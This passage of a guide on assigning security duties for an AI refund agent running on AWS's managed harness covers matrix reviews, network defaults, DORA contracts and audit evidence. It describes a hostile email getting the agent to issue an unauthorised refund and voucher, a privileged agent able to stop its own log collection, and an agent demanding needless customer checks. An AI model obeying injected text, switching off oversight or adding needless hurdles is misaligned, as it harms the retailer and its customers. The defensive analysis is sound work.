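Audit reports may not cover every question about the provider's part. In *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, Liber (2026) writes that cloud customers often have limited visibility into their providers' security controls and dependencies, which makes it harder to assess risk meaningfully. If AWS can't supply evidence for a duty, the retailer should leave that evidence cell blank, so the refund manager can at least see that the retailer is relying on trust.

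### What reopens the matrix

| Change | Example | Rows to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New default | The provider turns on memory for new agents | Decryption, role |
| New deployment mode | The team gives the agent administrator rights on its machine | Credentials, logging, stopping |
| New tool | The agent can issue store vouchers | Role, network, refund limit, logging |
| Higher autonomy | Employees stop approving large refunds | Approval, stopping |
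| Another organisation's agent | A courier's agent confirms that a parcel is lost | Identity, request contents, logging |

The managed harness has included a memory store by default since it became generally available, according to *Creating AI Agents in Minutes with AgentCore harness*, a blog post by the consultancy Caylent. A team that hadn't planned to store facts about shoppers would then need to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

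A single setting can change the deployment mode. AWS lets a team run an agent with elevated privileges on virtual machines in the customer's own account. The agent can then stop the AWS components that collect its logs, so the retailer could no longer rely on AWS to operate logging. AWS can still end the session and shut down the machine. Anyone with permission to create or update an agent can turn this mode on. CloudTrail records each change, so the platform team can set an alert for it.

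A new tool can give an agent a way around a limit that still works. If the 200-dollar rule covers only refunds, the gateway will at first refuse every voucher because no rule permits them. A developer may fix that by permitting all vouchers. An attacker could then use a hostile email to get a 200-dollar refund and a 500-dollar voucher, and the existing test of the refund limit would still pass.

Another organisation's agent brings in a party that the retailer doesn't control. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs. In each successive situation, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself. The retailer's photo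 agent fits the first situation, and a courier's agent under contract fits the second.

The third can arrive without any decision by the retailer. If a shopper's AI assistant writes to the support mailbox, the refund agent is dealing with another agent. That agent's owner has agreed to nothing, so the retailer can't assign the owner any duties and has to keep them all. These include limiting how often one shopper can ask for money, because an assistant could send hundreds of polite requests.

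The retailer's release process can catch a new tool or deployment mode, but it won't catch a default that AWS changes or a shopper who starts using an assistant, so someone has to read AWS's release notes and look at the mailbox. CoSAI advises organisations to review the autonomy level of agents that act more independently every quarter, which would be a convenient time to review the rest of the matrix.

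### Two rows after a move to the managed harness

Suppose the retailer runs its photo agent on its own servers, inside its private network, and then moves it to AWS's managed harness.

| Control | On the retailer's own servers | On the managed harness |
|---|---|---|
| What a request may contain | Platform team: check. Application team: everything else | AWS: default, operate. Platform team: check. Application team: configure, respond |
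| Outbound connections and lookups | Application team: check. Platform team: everything else | AWS: default, operate. Platform team: configure, respond. Application team: check |

In the first row, AWS takes over the loop's code and rejects requests that name a tool to run. The application team still has to control the model settings and skills in each request. The refund agent calls the photo agent, so if a hostile email fools the refund agent, it might pass on settings or skills from that email. The application team should have ordinary code build these requests from only a photograph and an order number.

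The second row becomes riskier. The photo agent started with the platform team's network rules on the retailer's servers, but on the harness it would start on the public network, AWS's default. A team that moved the agent to save work could therefore open the agent's route to the internet without changing a firewall rule.

Putting the harness in a private network requires work from both teams. The platform team has to create private endpoints for the harness to fetch its software through at the start of each session, and the application team has to give the execution role permission to fetch it. AWS's setup tool doesn't add that permission automatically. If either team forgets its part, the session fails to start, which the retailer would notice much sooner than it would notice an agent running on the public network.

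### What contracts and law fix

The retailer wrote the matrix, and AWS hasn't agreed to it. If the retailer writes "AWS: respond" beside an outage, AWS still owes only what it promised in the contract, which may be a small credit. The retailer should find the contract clause that supports each duty it assigns to a provider. If there isn't one, the retailer can negotiate one or prepare to handle the failure itself.

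Financial firms have less freedom to leave such gaps. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. A firm that uses a supplier remains "fully responsible" for its own obligations. Their contract must allocate both sides' rights and duties in writing. The supplier must help during an incident that involves its service, without extra charge or at a cost agreed beforehand.

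The requirements are stricter when a service supports a critical or important function. The firm must have a tested exit plan and the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The contract must also include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

An ordinary retailer isn't a financial firm under DORA, but a bank using a similar agent for disputed card payments is. Even if the bank's matrix made AWS accountable for operating the gateway, the bank would still answer to its supervisor if the gateway failed. The retailer can use DORA's list when it negotiates, although a supplier that must accept audits from banks might refuse them from a retailer.

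European authorities also oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on the list. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

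This oversight has limits. A critical supplier has 60 days to either agree to follow the overseer's recommendations or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. Those firms would then have to switch off their agents because of a fault they couldn't repair. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) also reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers.

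Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA. That is a good argument for overseeing suppliers, but most of the failures had other causes.

Other laws restrict what a matrix can assign. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the specific reasons it relied on. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an agent that checked applicants' identities for a consumer credit product. When several agents contributed to a decision, the lender had to be able to identify which factors had affected it, and ordinary debugging logs weren't enough.

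*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations deploying high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the rule closely resembles step 4 of the method above, because naming someone in a cell isn't enough if that person can't stop the agent.

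### The objection that a matrix becomes paperwork

A busy team can fill in every cell of the matrix, get it approved and never open it again. The matrix may then do harm, because a manager who sees a name beside "check" may assume that someone has done the check.

CoSAI's own guidance could encourage this. One of its measures of success is mapping 100% of an organisation's AI systems to the framework's layers, which a company could do without finding or fixing any faults. CoSAI also says that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", but gives no data on outcomes.

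Farrag and Saber found a gap of this kind in AI coding tools. They examined 121 documents, including the manuals of four tools and the terms of seven providers. The terms made users responsible for checking the tools' output, but the documentation described no record that would show whether a user had done so. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change. Cursor's terms leave the evaluation of output to the user, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates the output itself and records this as an approval.

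The study covers only what companies publish and does not examine what their customers do. Its claims about missing records also need some caution, because other readers refuted five of the original eight.

Work that isn't recorded in the paperwork can still make a difference. Farrag and Saber cite research on three open-source projects in which components had more defects after release when few people had taken part in reviewing the changes. This is a correlation, and difficult components might have both fewer reviewers and more defects. But it suggests that an approval is worth less when there was little discussion before it.

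Guda and colleagues provide contrary evidence, because their internal audit found problems that attack tests had missed. In their deployment, an outdated policy document caused the agent to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Logs of tool calls existed, but nobody could connect them to individual cases. Access reviews also found that agents were using accounts with far broader permissions than their tasks required. This evidence comes from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and auditing a live system involves much more than keeping a written matrix.

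None of this evidence compares companies that keep a matrix with similar companies that don't. It supports the checking more than the matrix, which is mainly useful for showing who should check what.

The retailer can make an empty matrix easier to recognise by recording a date, a result and a tester's name beside every test. A row without a recent result then counts as unowned, even if it names an owner. The refund manager can also ask an engineer to remove the 200-dollar limit from a test copy of the agent without telling the platform team. If every row is marked "pass" after the next round of tests, nobody ran the 201-dollar refund test, which would have failed without the limit.
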